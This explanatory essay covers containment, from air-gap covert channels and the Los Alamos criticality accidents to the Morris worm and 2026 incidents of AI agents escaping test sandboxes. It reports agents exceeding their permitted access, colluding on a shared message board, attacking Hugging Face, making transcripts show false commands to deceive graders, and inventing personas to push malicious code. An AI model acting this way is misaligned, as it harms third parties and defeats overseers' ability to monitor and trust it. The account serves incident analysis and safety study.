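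Insiders can cross an air gap without malware. In November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, said that attackers could not reach its isolated networks from outside, so the threat now came from insiders. There is no public count of how often employees have deliberately carried data out, but they may well have done it more often than malware has.

### Lampson's confinement problem

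In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how customers could use somebody else's program without the program leaking their data to its owner. Suppose a firm runs a rented tax program on its accounts. The program might write the figures to a hidden file or send a message, and an operating system can forbid both. It might also hide information in something it has to send, such as its bill, where an odd number of pence could mean yes and an even number no. Or it might compute heavily for one second and idle for the next, while another program on the same machine measures how much the computer slows down. Lampson called this last method, which uses something not intended for communication, a "covert channel."

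His simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. If that is impractical, the customer has to fix in advance everything that outsiders can observe, for example by making every job cost the same and take the same time. This is wasteful because every job must then take as long as the slowest one. But a program that can choose in which second of an hour to finish can convey log₂ 3,600, or nearly 12, bits per job, so eleven jobs are enough to leak a 128-bit password.

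An air gap applies total isolation to a whole computer rather than a single program. But the computer still shares air, light and often electrical wiring with its surroundings, and researchers have tried to use each as a covert channel.

### Sound, light, heat and radio

In each experiment, a program on the isolated computer sends a bit by making part of the machine behave in one of two ways, one for 0 and the other for 1, and a receiver detects which.

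Guri's RAMBO experiment sent data by radio. Moving data between a processor and its memory produces changing currents, which emit radio waves. By controlling the memory activity, his program sent 1,000 bits per second over three metres, or 100 bits per second over seven metres. Running the program inside a virtual machine made little difference, with fewer than 1 per cent of the bits arriving wrong, so software isolation doesn't necessarily block this kind of channel.

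The fastest optical method in the table below comes from *LED-it-GO* (2017), in which a program sent up to 4,000 bits per second by flickering a hard drive's activity light. A sensor or camera needs a line of sight to the light, so a closed blind or a piece of tape blocks the signal.

Sound doesn't need a line of sight. In his smartwatch experiment, Guri played tones too high for most people to hear, and a watch picked them up more than six metres away at up to 50 bits per second. The results at the edge of that range are erratic. At 50 bits per second, the signal from a laptop disappeared at eight metres but came through perfectly at nine, and Guri says reflections may be the reason. The error rates rise in steps of about one in 24, which suggests that each was measured on a message of only about 24 bits.

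A computer can still leak data through sound after its speakers are removed. Researchers have signalled with cooling fans in *Fansmitter* (2016), with the noise of a hard drive in *DiskFiltration* (2016), and with the faint sounds a screen makes as its pixels change in *PIXHELL Attack* (2024). The first two methods are slow, at about 900 and 10,000 bits an hour. An earlier team sent data between computers 19.7 metres apart at 20 bits per second, the longest distance among the acoustic experiments.

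Heat carries data far more slowly. In *BitWhisper* (2015), one computer heated up and the temperature sensors in another, at most 40 centimetres away, detected the change. The method works in both directions, which is unusual, but at no more than eight bits an hour. *MAGNETO* (2018) used a processor's magnetic field, which a nearby phone's compass sensor can measure.

In the newest experiment, *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) used USB power to send data at 0.2 to 1 bit per second. They switched a USB device on and off, or a phone between charging and not charging. Someone read the data by watching the device, or an app on the phone recorded its charging state. The team also picked up a radio signal, but only with the antenna touching the cable. They compare their method with earlier work, including PowerHammer, which signals through the current that a computer draws from the mains.

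The last column of the table shows how long a 4,096-bit encryption key, a long but common size, would take at the highest rate.

| Medium | Experiment | Distance | Highest rate | Time for the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | *LED-it-GO* | Line of sight | 4,000 bits per second | 1 second |
| Radio | RAMBO | 3 metres | 1,000 bits per second | 4 seconds |
| Mains current | PowerHammer | Along the wiring | 1,000 bits per second | 4 seconds |
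| Ultrasound | SmartAttack | Over 6 metres | 50 bits per second | 82 seconds |
| Magnetism | *MAGNETO* | A nearby telephone | 5 bits per second | 14 minutes |
| USB power | Choi and colleagues | A connected or visible device | 1 bit per second | 68 minutes |
| Heat | *BitWhisper* | 40 centimetres | 8 bits per hour | 21 days |

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker already has a program running on the isolated computer and a receiver close by. Choi and colleagues also assume full administrator rights, and Guri's smartwatch method requires infecting the watch as well. These conditions are demanding for an ordinary office. Somebody first has to get the program across the gap, and anyone who can do that with a USB drive can probably bring the data out on it too.

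A containment laboratory is in a worse position, because it has deliberately put the suspect program on the isolated computer. The only thing missing is a receiver, which requires somebody outside who wants the data, knows what signal to expect, and can get a suitable device within a few metres. If the artefact is a spy agency's malware, its makers might manage this, but signals such as flickering lights have no effect, even over years, if nobody outside is looking for them.

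### A key and a terabyte

At 1,000 bits per second, a 4,096-bit key takes about 4.1 seconds to send. In Guri's radio tests at that speed and a distance of three metres, between 2 and 4 per cent of the bits were wrong, which would mean roughly 80 to 160 errors in the key. The sender has to add spare bits so that the receiver can correct them, which in theory brings the time to about five seconds at best. That is still quick enough for a visitor with a radio receiver in a bag to pick up the key.

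A large AI model might occupy a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At the same rate, sending it would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years. Even with the flickering hard-drive light, it would take more than 60 years. Guri also tried rates of 5,000 bits per second and above, but more than 5 per cent of the bits were then usually wrong.

Copying a terabyte to a portable disk at 100 megabytes per second takes about 2.8 hours, and someone can then carry the disk out in a pocket. If copying and carrying take three hours in total, the average rate is about 740 million bits per second, 740,000 times that of the radio channel.

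Slow channels therefore contain large artefacts much better than small ones. The Slammer worm, which spread around the internet within minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits, so the radio channel could carry all of it in three seconds. An artefact can also do damage without leaving, since sending out a password it has found for an outside system may be enough.

### Carried media and exotic channels

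In publicly known cases, carried media have mattered far more than exotic channels. The record has gaps, since an attacker clever enough to use radio might also avoid discovery. But a program that signals by radio must contain instructions for doing so, and analysts who take it apart would probably find them. Three of the 17 toolkits are known only from Vault 7, a collection of leaked documents about the CIA's hacking tools, so their discovery did not depend on a security company catching them in use. These three also relied on USB drives.

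Seventeen toolkits are too few to rule out the use of exotic channels. If 16 per cent of all such toolkits used one, a random sample of 17 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.84¹⁷ is about 0.05). The 17 weren't a random sample either, so ESET's finding shows only that exotic channels are uncommon among known attacks. The interception at the cipher centre in 1943 showed that working equipment can leak signals even without malware.

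Carried media are also likely to dominate because someone has to get the hostile program onto the isolated computer before it can send anything by sound or radio, and a USB drive can both deliver the program and carry data out quickly. ESET recommends that defenders address the methods attackers have actually used before the theoretical ones. For a containment laboratory, that means deciding who may carry a disk through the door, and what happens to it afterwards, before paying for copper shielding.

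## What happens when experiments are run informally?

Rules about who may carry a disk don't help when someone decides that a test is too small to need them. For example, a researcher might open a suspicious file on an office laptop, or run a new AI agent on a home computer to see what it can do. An experiment is informal if only the experimenter has agreed to it, if the containment doesn't suit the artefact, or if there is no written record. The cases below differ in which of these conditions they meet.

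The usual argument against informal experiments is that the experimenter saves time while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose an isolated computer takes two hours to set up, and working without one brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that takes other people 10,000 hours to repair. Skipping the isolation saves the experimenter two hours but creates an average of ten hours of work for others. An experimenter who counts only their own time will skip it and nearly always get away with it, which makes the next shortcut look safer. Fines and a damaged reputation make the experimenter bear some of the harm, but only when someone traces the accident to its source.

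### The most optimistic person decides

Even people who consider the harm to everyone can run too many dangerous experiments. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with a random error. Most members will recognise a harmful action as harmful, but it goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value badly enough. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, when many other people could have done so but hadn't. He reportedly said that a few "could do little harm".

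Let V be the true value of the action, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error, and let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. One person wrongly judges a harmful action worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V). If N people make independent errors, at least one of them acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table applies this formula to normally distributed errors.

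| People able to act | Mildly harmful (V = −0.5) | Harmful (V = −1) | Very harmful (V = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

A single person would run the very harmful experiment about one time in 44. When twenty people can run it, it goes ahead more than a third of the time, even though each person is no more likely to run it than before.

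A similar problem occurs at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than they think the prize is worth, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that experimenters should likewise demand a margin of safety. In their example, the true values of actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates. A person acting alone should then go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of at least 1. Few people can put numbers on their hunches, so talking to the others or voting is more practical. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February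 1975.

The figures in the table are probably too high for a real group, because colleagues who trained together tend to make the same mistakes. If five people always made identical errors, the 58 per cent would fall back to 16 per cent. The opposite problem arises where any one person can block an experiment, because the most pessimistic person then decides and too few useful experiments take place.

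### Two deaths at Los Alamos

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Most neutrons escape from a small lump, but a surrounding layer of another material, called a reflector, sends some of them back. With enough reflector the lump becomes critical, meaning the chain reaction sustains itself, and with slightly more the reaction grows very fast. In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos, the American atomic bomb laboratory, measured how much reflector it took to make a lump critical by adding reflector by hand and watching neutron counters.

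*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), Los Alamos's own history of such events, describes an accident there on 21 August 1945. An experimenter, alone except for an Army guard, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. The counters showed that the last brick would take the pile past critical. As he pulled the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the centre of the pile. He pushed it off and took the pile apart, but he had received about 510 rem, a dose that kills most people who go untreated, and he died within a month. The guard received about 50 rem.

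Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, another physicist, Louis Slotin, showed several people how to bring the same sphere close to critical with two half-shells of beryllium. He held the upper shell with his thumb through a hole in the top and used the tip of a screwdriver to keep one edge off the lower shell. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later, and the seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem. *Criticality and Radiation Accidents*, an online history, reports that Slotin and Harry Daghlian, the physicist killed in the earlier accident, had both helped to assemble the plutonium core for the first atomic bomb test. Few people knew more about the danger than they did.

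Daghlian and Slotin had also been warned. By later accounts, Daghlian broke a rule against working alone, and Slotin left out the spacers that would have kept the shells apart. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, reportedly told Slotin he would be dead within a year if he carried on. Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin was giving a demonstration in peacetime, so wartime urgency is a weak explanation for the hand methods, though people often give it. In both arrangements, anything the experimenter dropped brought the assembly closer to critical.

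After Slotin's death the laboratory stopped assembling such cores by hand and moved the operators a quarter of a mile away, but they kept making mistakes. In February 1951 two masses of uranium swung together under water and produced about ten times as many fissions as Daghlian's accident. Nobody received a dose, and the area was in use again two days later. In April 1952 two people independently made the same error in calculating how many uranium plates were safe to stack. They hadn't plotted a graph that the regulations required and that would have revealed the error. This burst was also larger than either of the fatal ones, and again it hurt nobody. Distance protected people even when they broke the rules, which is a good reason to prefer it to urging them to be careful. Elsewhere, experimenters continued to die beside their assemblies, two at Chelyabinsk-70 in the Soviet Union in 1968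 and one at Sarov in Russia in 1997.

McLaughlin and colleagues also examined 22 accidents in plants that process nuclear material. Each accident had several causes, and equipment failure was never a major one. At least one person died after a supervisor improvised to get a process back within its limits before managers found out. Many of the accidents happened during unusual operations, though the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one accident a year. Since the mid-1960s, there has been about one every ten years. The review attributes this drop to specialist safety staff, vessels whose shape makes a chain reaction harder to start, and written standards.

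Nuclear accidents only partly fit the argument about who bears the harm. None of the 22 accidents had significant radiation effects beyond the site, so the people at risk were mainly the workers. But the seven people with Slotin hadn't chosen to balance the shell on a screwdriver, and most of them, like the guard with Daghlian, couldn't have judged how close the assembly was to critical.

### Cohen's virus and the Morris worm

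On 3 November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of a program that would copy itself into other programs. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that Cohen had a working version after eight hours and obtained the administrators' permission within a week. He hid the virus in a new program for displaying files and announced that program on the system's bulletin board.

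As precautions, Cohen carried out each infection by hand, encrypted the parts of the code so that nobody could reuse them, and left traces that would show where the virus had gone. In five trials, the virus gave him complete control of the computer in half an hour on average, and once in under five minutes. He then cleaned the infected files. Cohen reports no damage and says that users didn't notice any delay, but in the Los Angeles Times article *A University Professor’s ‘Startling’ Experiments Began It All*, a colleague named Reed recalls that the virus filled the computer's memory.

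The administrators then banned all further security experiments, including ones that might have helped them detect a virus. Cohen spent months asking to repeat the test on other systems, with their staff watching, but a security officer would not even read his proposals. One determined opponent was deciding for everybody, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Cohen argued that a ban stops only trustworthy people, because anyone who intends harm will ignore it.

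He eventually found groups willing to let him experiment. In July 1984 he demonstrated a virus on a Univac computer that its owners had set aside for the purpose, with one terminal and one printer. The computer followed a strict military model for keeping secrets apart, but the virus still moved from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting any bug. In August another group let him measure how users shared programs. A few people did most of the sharing, and administrators tended to run new programs as soon as someone announced them, so protecting a small number of accounts would have slowed a virus greatly.

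The next famous experiment had no host and no supervision. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said he wanted to show that network security was inadequate and intended the worm to spread without drawing attention.

The worm checked each computer for a running copy of itself. An administrator could have stopped it by making the computer always report one, so Morris programmed the worm to ignore that report one time in seven. He had underestimated how often the worm would reach computers that were already infected. A machine that it reached 70 times would collect about ten extra copies, and many machines slowed to a halt. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing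 the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, but the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, says he was there when people made it up. Somebody guessed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them. The court estimated that the cost at each site ranged from $200 to more than $53,000.

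Morris could probably have discovered his error with a dozen computers on a closed network, where he would have seen the copies accumulate. Cohen had needed less than that for the Univac test. Both students were studying much the same thing and found serious weaknesses, but strangers had to clean up after Morris's experiment.

### Rules for malware research

Researchers who study malware can't always copy the Univac arrangement. Much modern malware does little until it has contacted its owner's server for instructions, so an analyst may learn almost nothing by running it on a completely isolated computer. But an analyst who relies on outside servers can't repeat an experiment once those servers change or disappear, as Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*. Malware with unrestricted internet access may also send spam or attack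 other people's computers.

*GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for studying malware in which each connection is considered separately. All traffic from the infected machine passes through a gateway, which at first lets nothing out. The analysts look at what the malware tried to do, then allow only the connections that they understand and the experiment needs, such as a request for instructions. The gateway can also slow a connection, alter its contents or divert it. Spam goes to an imitation mail server that accepts every message and delivers none, and an attempt to infect another computer can go to a second contained machine, where the analysts can watch it succeed. This takes much more work than disconnecting the machine from the network, and it still depends on the analysts correctly recognising what is harmless.

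Few malware researchers seem to have taken much trouble over containment. Kreibich and colleagues complained that researchers often treated it superficially or ignored it. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) reviewed 36 papers published between 2006 and 2011, 28 of which described experiments that called for containment. In 71 per cent of those 28, they could not tell whether the researchers had contained the malware at all. Only 21 per cent clearly had, even though the reviewers gave doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt. Papers at the leading conferences did only slightly better.

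Conferences limit the length of papers, so researchers may leave out precautions they took, and these figures measure reporting more than practice. But reviewers and readers could not tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, and a researcher who skipped containment faced little risk of rejection for it. Rossow and colleagues recommend that researchers at least divert spam and infection attempts, block attacks that flood other computers with traffic, and report these measures and any breaches in their papers. They also recommend considering internet access, which researchers had allowed in three-quarters of the 36 papers, because experiments without it are less realistic.

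### PromptLock and AI coding agents

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts files and demands payment. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used a freely available language model to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning and security companies collect them. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as their own laboratory prototype, which they had uploaded during testing. They said it wouldn't work outside the laboratory, and nobody has reported any victims.

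As far as anyone knows, the researchers had contained the running program. But a copy of the file left the laboratory in an ordinary step of the research, without a label that would have let ESET identify it. Everyone took the New York University prototype for live malware, a far less dangerous mistake than Dugway's, which was to mail live anthrax that everyone believed was dead. Security staff around the world still lost some time, and the release could have led to worse if the prototype had been a finished weapon.

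Many people now experiment informally with AI as part of their working day. A programmer who starts a coding agent is running software that nobody can fully predict and that often has access to the programmer's own files and passwords. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of such agents. Only 26 (38 per cent) currently ran the agent in an isolated environment, and 35 had never done so. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought it was not worth the effort for their purposes.

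Prasakis calls the survey informal, and he recruited respondents through his own contacts, a Zurich start-up community and his university. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so he suspects that sandbox use is lower among programmers generally. However, seven of the 35 people who had never used a separate sandbox said that the one built into their agent was sufficient, so some of them had some isolation. Prasakis was also developing his own sandbox, so he had some interest in finding that people needed a better one.

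People who had used sandboxes most often had trouble getting network connections to work, setting up their tools again from scratch, and moving files in and out. These problems all follow directly from the isolation. A designer can remove them only by opening a path through the isolation, and Prasakis does so knowingly. His sandbox gives the agent full access to the folder the user starts it in, because he says people expect this, and he lists the possible destruction of that folder as an accepted risk.

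### How strong is the case for informal work?

Outsiders without a laboratory find real faults. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples in which a sentence hidden in ordinary text made a language model ignore its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the technique prompt injection, and it remains one of the main worries about AI agents. Goodside needed little more than an account with the service. If he had first needed committee approval and a certified facility, someone at a large company might have found the problem later and kept quiet about it.

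History also offers some support. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is far from clear that people would have been better off if dissenters had always deferred to the group, and an online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its reply on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of past centuries were so deferential that some excess boldness did them good. Both answers are plausible but hard to test, because nobody has a list of the bold experiments that failed.

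The objection that heavy rules confine research to rich institutions is strongest in biology, where high-containment buildings are expensive to run. It is weaker in computing, because anybody with a spare computer can do something similar to Cohen's Univac experiment, which took two weeks on a borrowed machine. Requiring isolation for self-copying programs would exclude hardly anyone, but requiring accreditation would exclude most students.

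None of this justifies Slotin's demonstration, since a remote machine could have made any measurement it yielded. Cohen's case is evidence against blanket bans, but it doesn't support working without permission, precautions or a record, because he had all three. Morris is harder to judge. He exposed real flaws, people repaired them, and within weeks the US government had funded a permanent centre for responding to such emergencies. A polite report might have achieved less, since administrators had taken little notice of Cohen. But Morris could have demonstrated the flaws on a closed network instead of testing the worm on thousands of other people's computers. With PromptLock, a line of text in the file would probably have been enough to identify it as research.

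The risk of running a coding agent without a sandbox depends on what the agent can access. A hobbyist may be risking only a folder of holiday photographs, but an engineer whose agent can use the passwords to a hospital's computers is risking other people's safety, and even a small chance of an accident adds up over thousands of sessions. The amount of containment should depend on what the artefact could do to people who haven't agreed to the experiment. The fame of the experimenter's institution is a poor guide to that danger, as Los Alamos showed.

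Requiring one other person's agreement would be a much lighter rule than requiring a committee's. If five people can each run the harmful experiment in the table's middle column, and any one of them may go ahead alone, it happens 58 per cent of the time. If at least two must favour it, this falls to about 18 per cent. The rule would rarely block a good experiment. If the experiment's true value is +1, at least two of the five will favour it more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures again assume independent errors, but the two people who miscounted the uranium plates in 1952 made the same error. It would be better to ask somebody who was trained differently, or who would have to clean up afterwards.

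## How did AI systems under test reach outside systems in 2026?

Most of the programmers Prasakis surveyed ran AI agents on their own computers with little isolation. The organisations that build and test the most capable models take much more care, using sandboxes, written procedures and security staff. Yet in July and August 2026, several of them reported that models under test had broken into third parties' computers or tried to.

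### Testing without safeguards

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know the most it could do in a cyberattack. Public versions come with classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests. A test with the classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers, and would miss what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI therefore switch the classifiers off for cybersecurity tests.

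Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, on another computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The instructions ask for an attack, so a model that refused to attack anything would fail. The remaining protections are the model's safety training and the test environment. Nobody yet knows how well a new model's safety training works, so the environment has to be the main protection. A test without classifiers needs stronger isolation, just as a BSL-4 laboratory takes extra precautions because no vaccine exists.

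The missing safeguards would probably have helped. After its incident, OpenAI designed a test to measure how often its models compromised systems outside the exercise. OpenAI reported that, in preliminary experiments, models with the instructions and software that its coding customers get did this less than 1 per cent as often as models with the sparser set-up it uses in research.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

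The best-documented case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. Each agent worked in its own container and got software packages from the internal mirror described earlier, which ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

Artifactory stood in for the public registries, but it also weakened the separation between the containers. Their isolation from both the internet and each other depended on this one program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory doesn't keep different users' activity apart. OpenAI had also given many containers the same login, so one agent could leave a file for another to read without exploiting any flaw.

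#### The warnings

OpenAI's account of the early signs begins on 8 May, with the agent that tried to reach missing files for a spreadsheet, but its list of events dates the first file that an agent wrote to Artifactory, the package store, to 20 April. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response.

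On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator privileges on Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff investigated and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Despite these findings, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Signs of an attack are easy to explain away in a test where agents are told to attack software. The agents carried on until their heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

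Responders took Artifactory offline on 5 July and brought a rebuilt copy online early the next day. They had removed the shared login and blocked the routes that agents had exploited. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. But the rebuilt copy still linked the containers to the outside world and had other, undiscovered flaws. Agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt copy came online, and set up a new message board the same day. The agents that set it up ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use.

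OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board at the time of the repair or did not grasp its significance. The staff who handled the June alert knew about it. The company therefore restarted the tests without using what its own staff had found.

#### The intrusion

On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to reach the internet from its virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through Artifactory instead. Evaluators already knew that models might break out of containers, and researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI published a benchmark in 2026 that measures this ability.

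Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI let the three examine its records on its premises for six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis and OpenAI's 37-page account both came out on 26 August.

They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents used login credentials left exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

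Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged activity in the company's own network, which at first seemed unrelated. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and on 20 July the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. By then, agents had been able to access the internet for 12 days, and 55 days had passed since they first got out in May.

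The activity on 19 July came partly from a different model, whose agents had found digital keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator powers. Cleanup after an escape therefore has to include whatever the artefact left behind, whether on a computer or in a laboratory.

#### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

Many of the ExploitGym tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, which is more than the 22 per cent that remain unsolved. Both figures could be right if models solved some tasks by other routes.

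OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader would check their work. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But their instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject them. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better, since agents that already had the flags had little reason to steal them.

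The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent still joined in. They wrote that the research would help the other agents on the board.

Some agents, trying to deceive the grader, also found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators read roughly 1,300 transcripts and found such entries in at least 96. The entries they found were all small, obvious tests, but evaluators depend on transcripts to find out what a model did.

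#### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' analysis, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge they can't rule out that it misled them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

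A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases and to be able to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder adds that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, including escapes from tests and falsified results.

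### One testing company and three developers

After OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next day had found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. All three involved test environments supplied by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company. As described earlier, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it with access. The prompts also described the environment as a simulation and did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

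In the incident Anthropic considers most damaging, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and found the real company instead. It obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

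In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding the company was real. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic says that it or Irregular could have found the open connection sooner by checking every internet path before the tests or watching the logs during them.

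Other developers had also bought tests from Irregular. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case. As before, the prompt told the models they had no internet access, and a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model broke into the real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a model from Meta also reached the internet and compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open.

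Three competing companies had the same gap in their containment because they used the same supplier, Irregular. Its test environment was a shared service, like Artifactory or the drain at Pirbright. A developer that hires an outside specialist can easily assume that the specialist has checked the connections.

Anthropic's first review relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The first known use of the open connection therefore came about six months before anyone noticed it.

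### Open internet at AISI

AISI started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The agents had to break into simulated networks, and AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs mentioned earlier. Most were part of one long attempt by an agent running on Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

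The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. According to OpenAI's post of 4 August, GPT-5.6 Sol also used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI had kept its agents in virtual machines, but they had internet access and could share resources through GitHub, much as OpenAI's agents had through Artifactory.

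On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. They were lucky that the agent had used such a conspicuous network, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

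The instructions also listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also broke the limits set for them in runs where they had everything they needed.

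### How the openings came to light

The table compares the three incidents. Its last row shows the time from the first known outside access to the day the organisation understood what its agents had done.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of opening | A shared service with unknown flaws | A connection that both companies believed closed | Internet access given on purpose |
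| Who noticed | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Time taken | 55 days from the first access in May, or 12 from the access in July | About three months for the April incident; about seven for the January one | Up to three days |

The incident involving AISI's deliberate opening came to light soonest. AISI staff knew the path existed and were monitoring what left their systems, though not specifically for this test. At Irregular, the connection wasn't supposed to exist, and nobody was monitoring it. Three incidents are too few to show that deliberate openings are generally easier to police, especially since Tor traffic is easy to notice.

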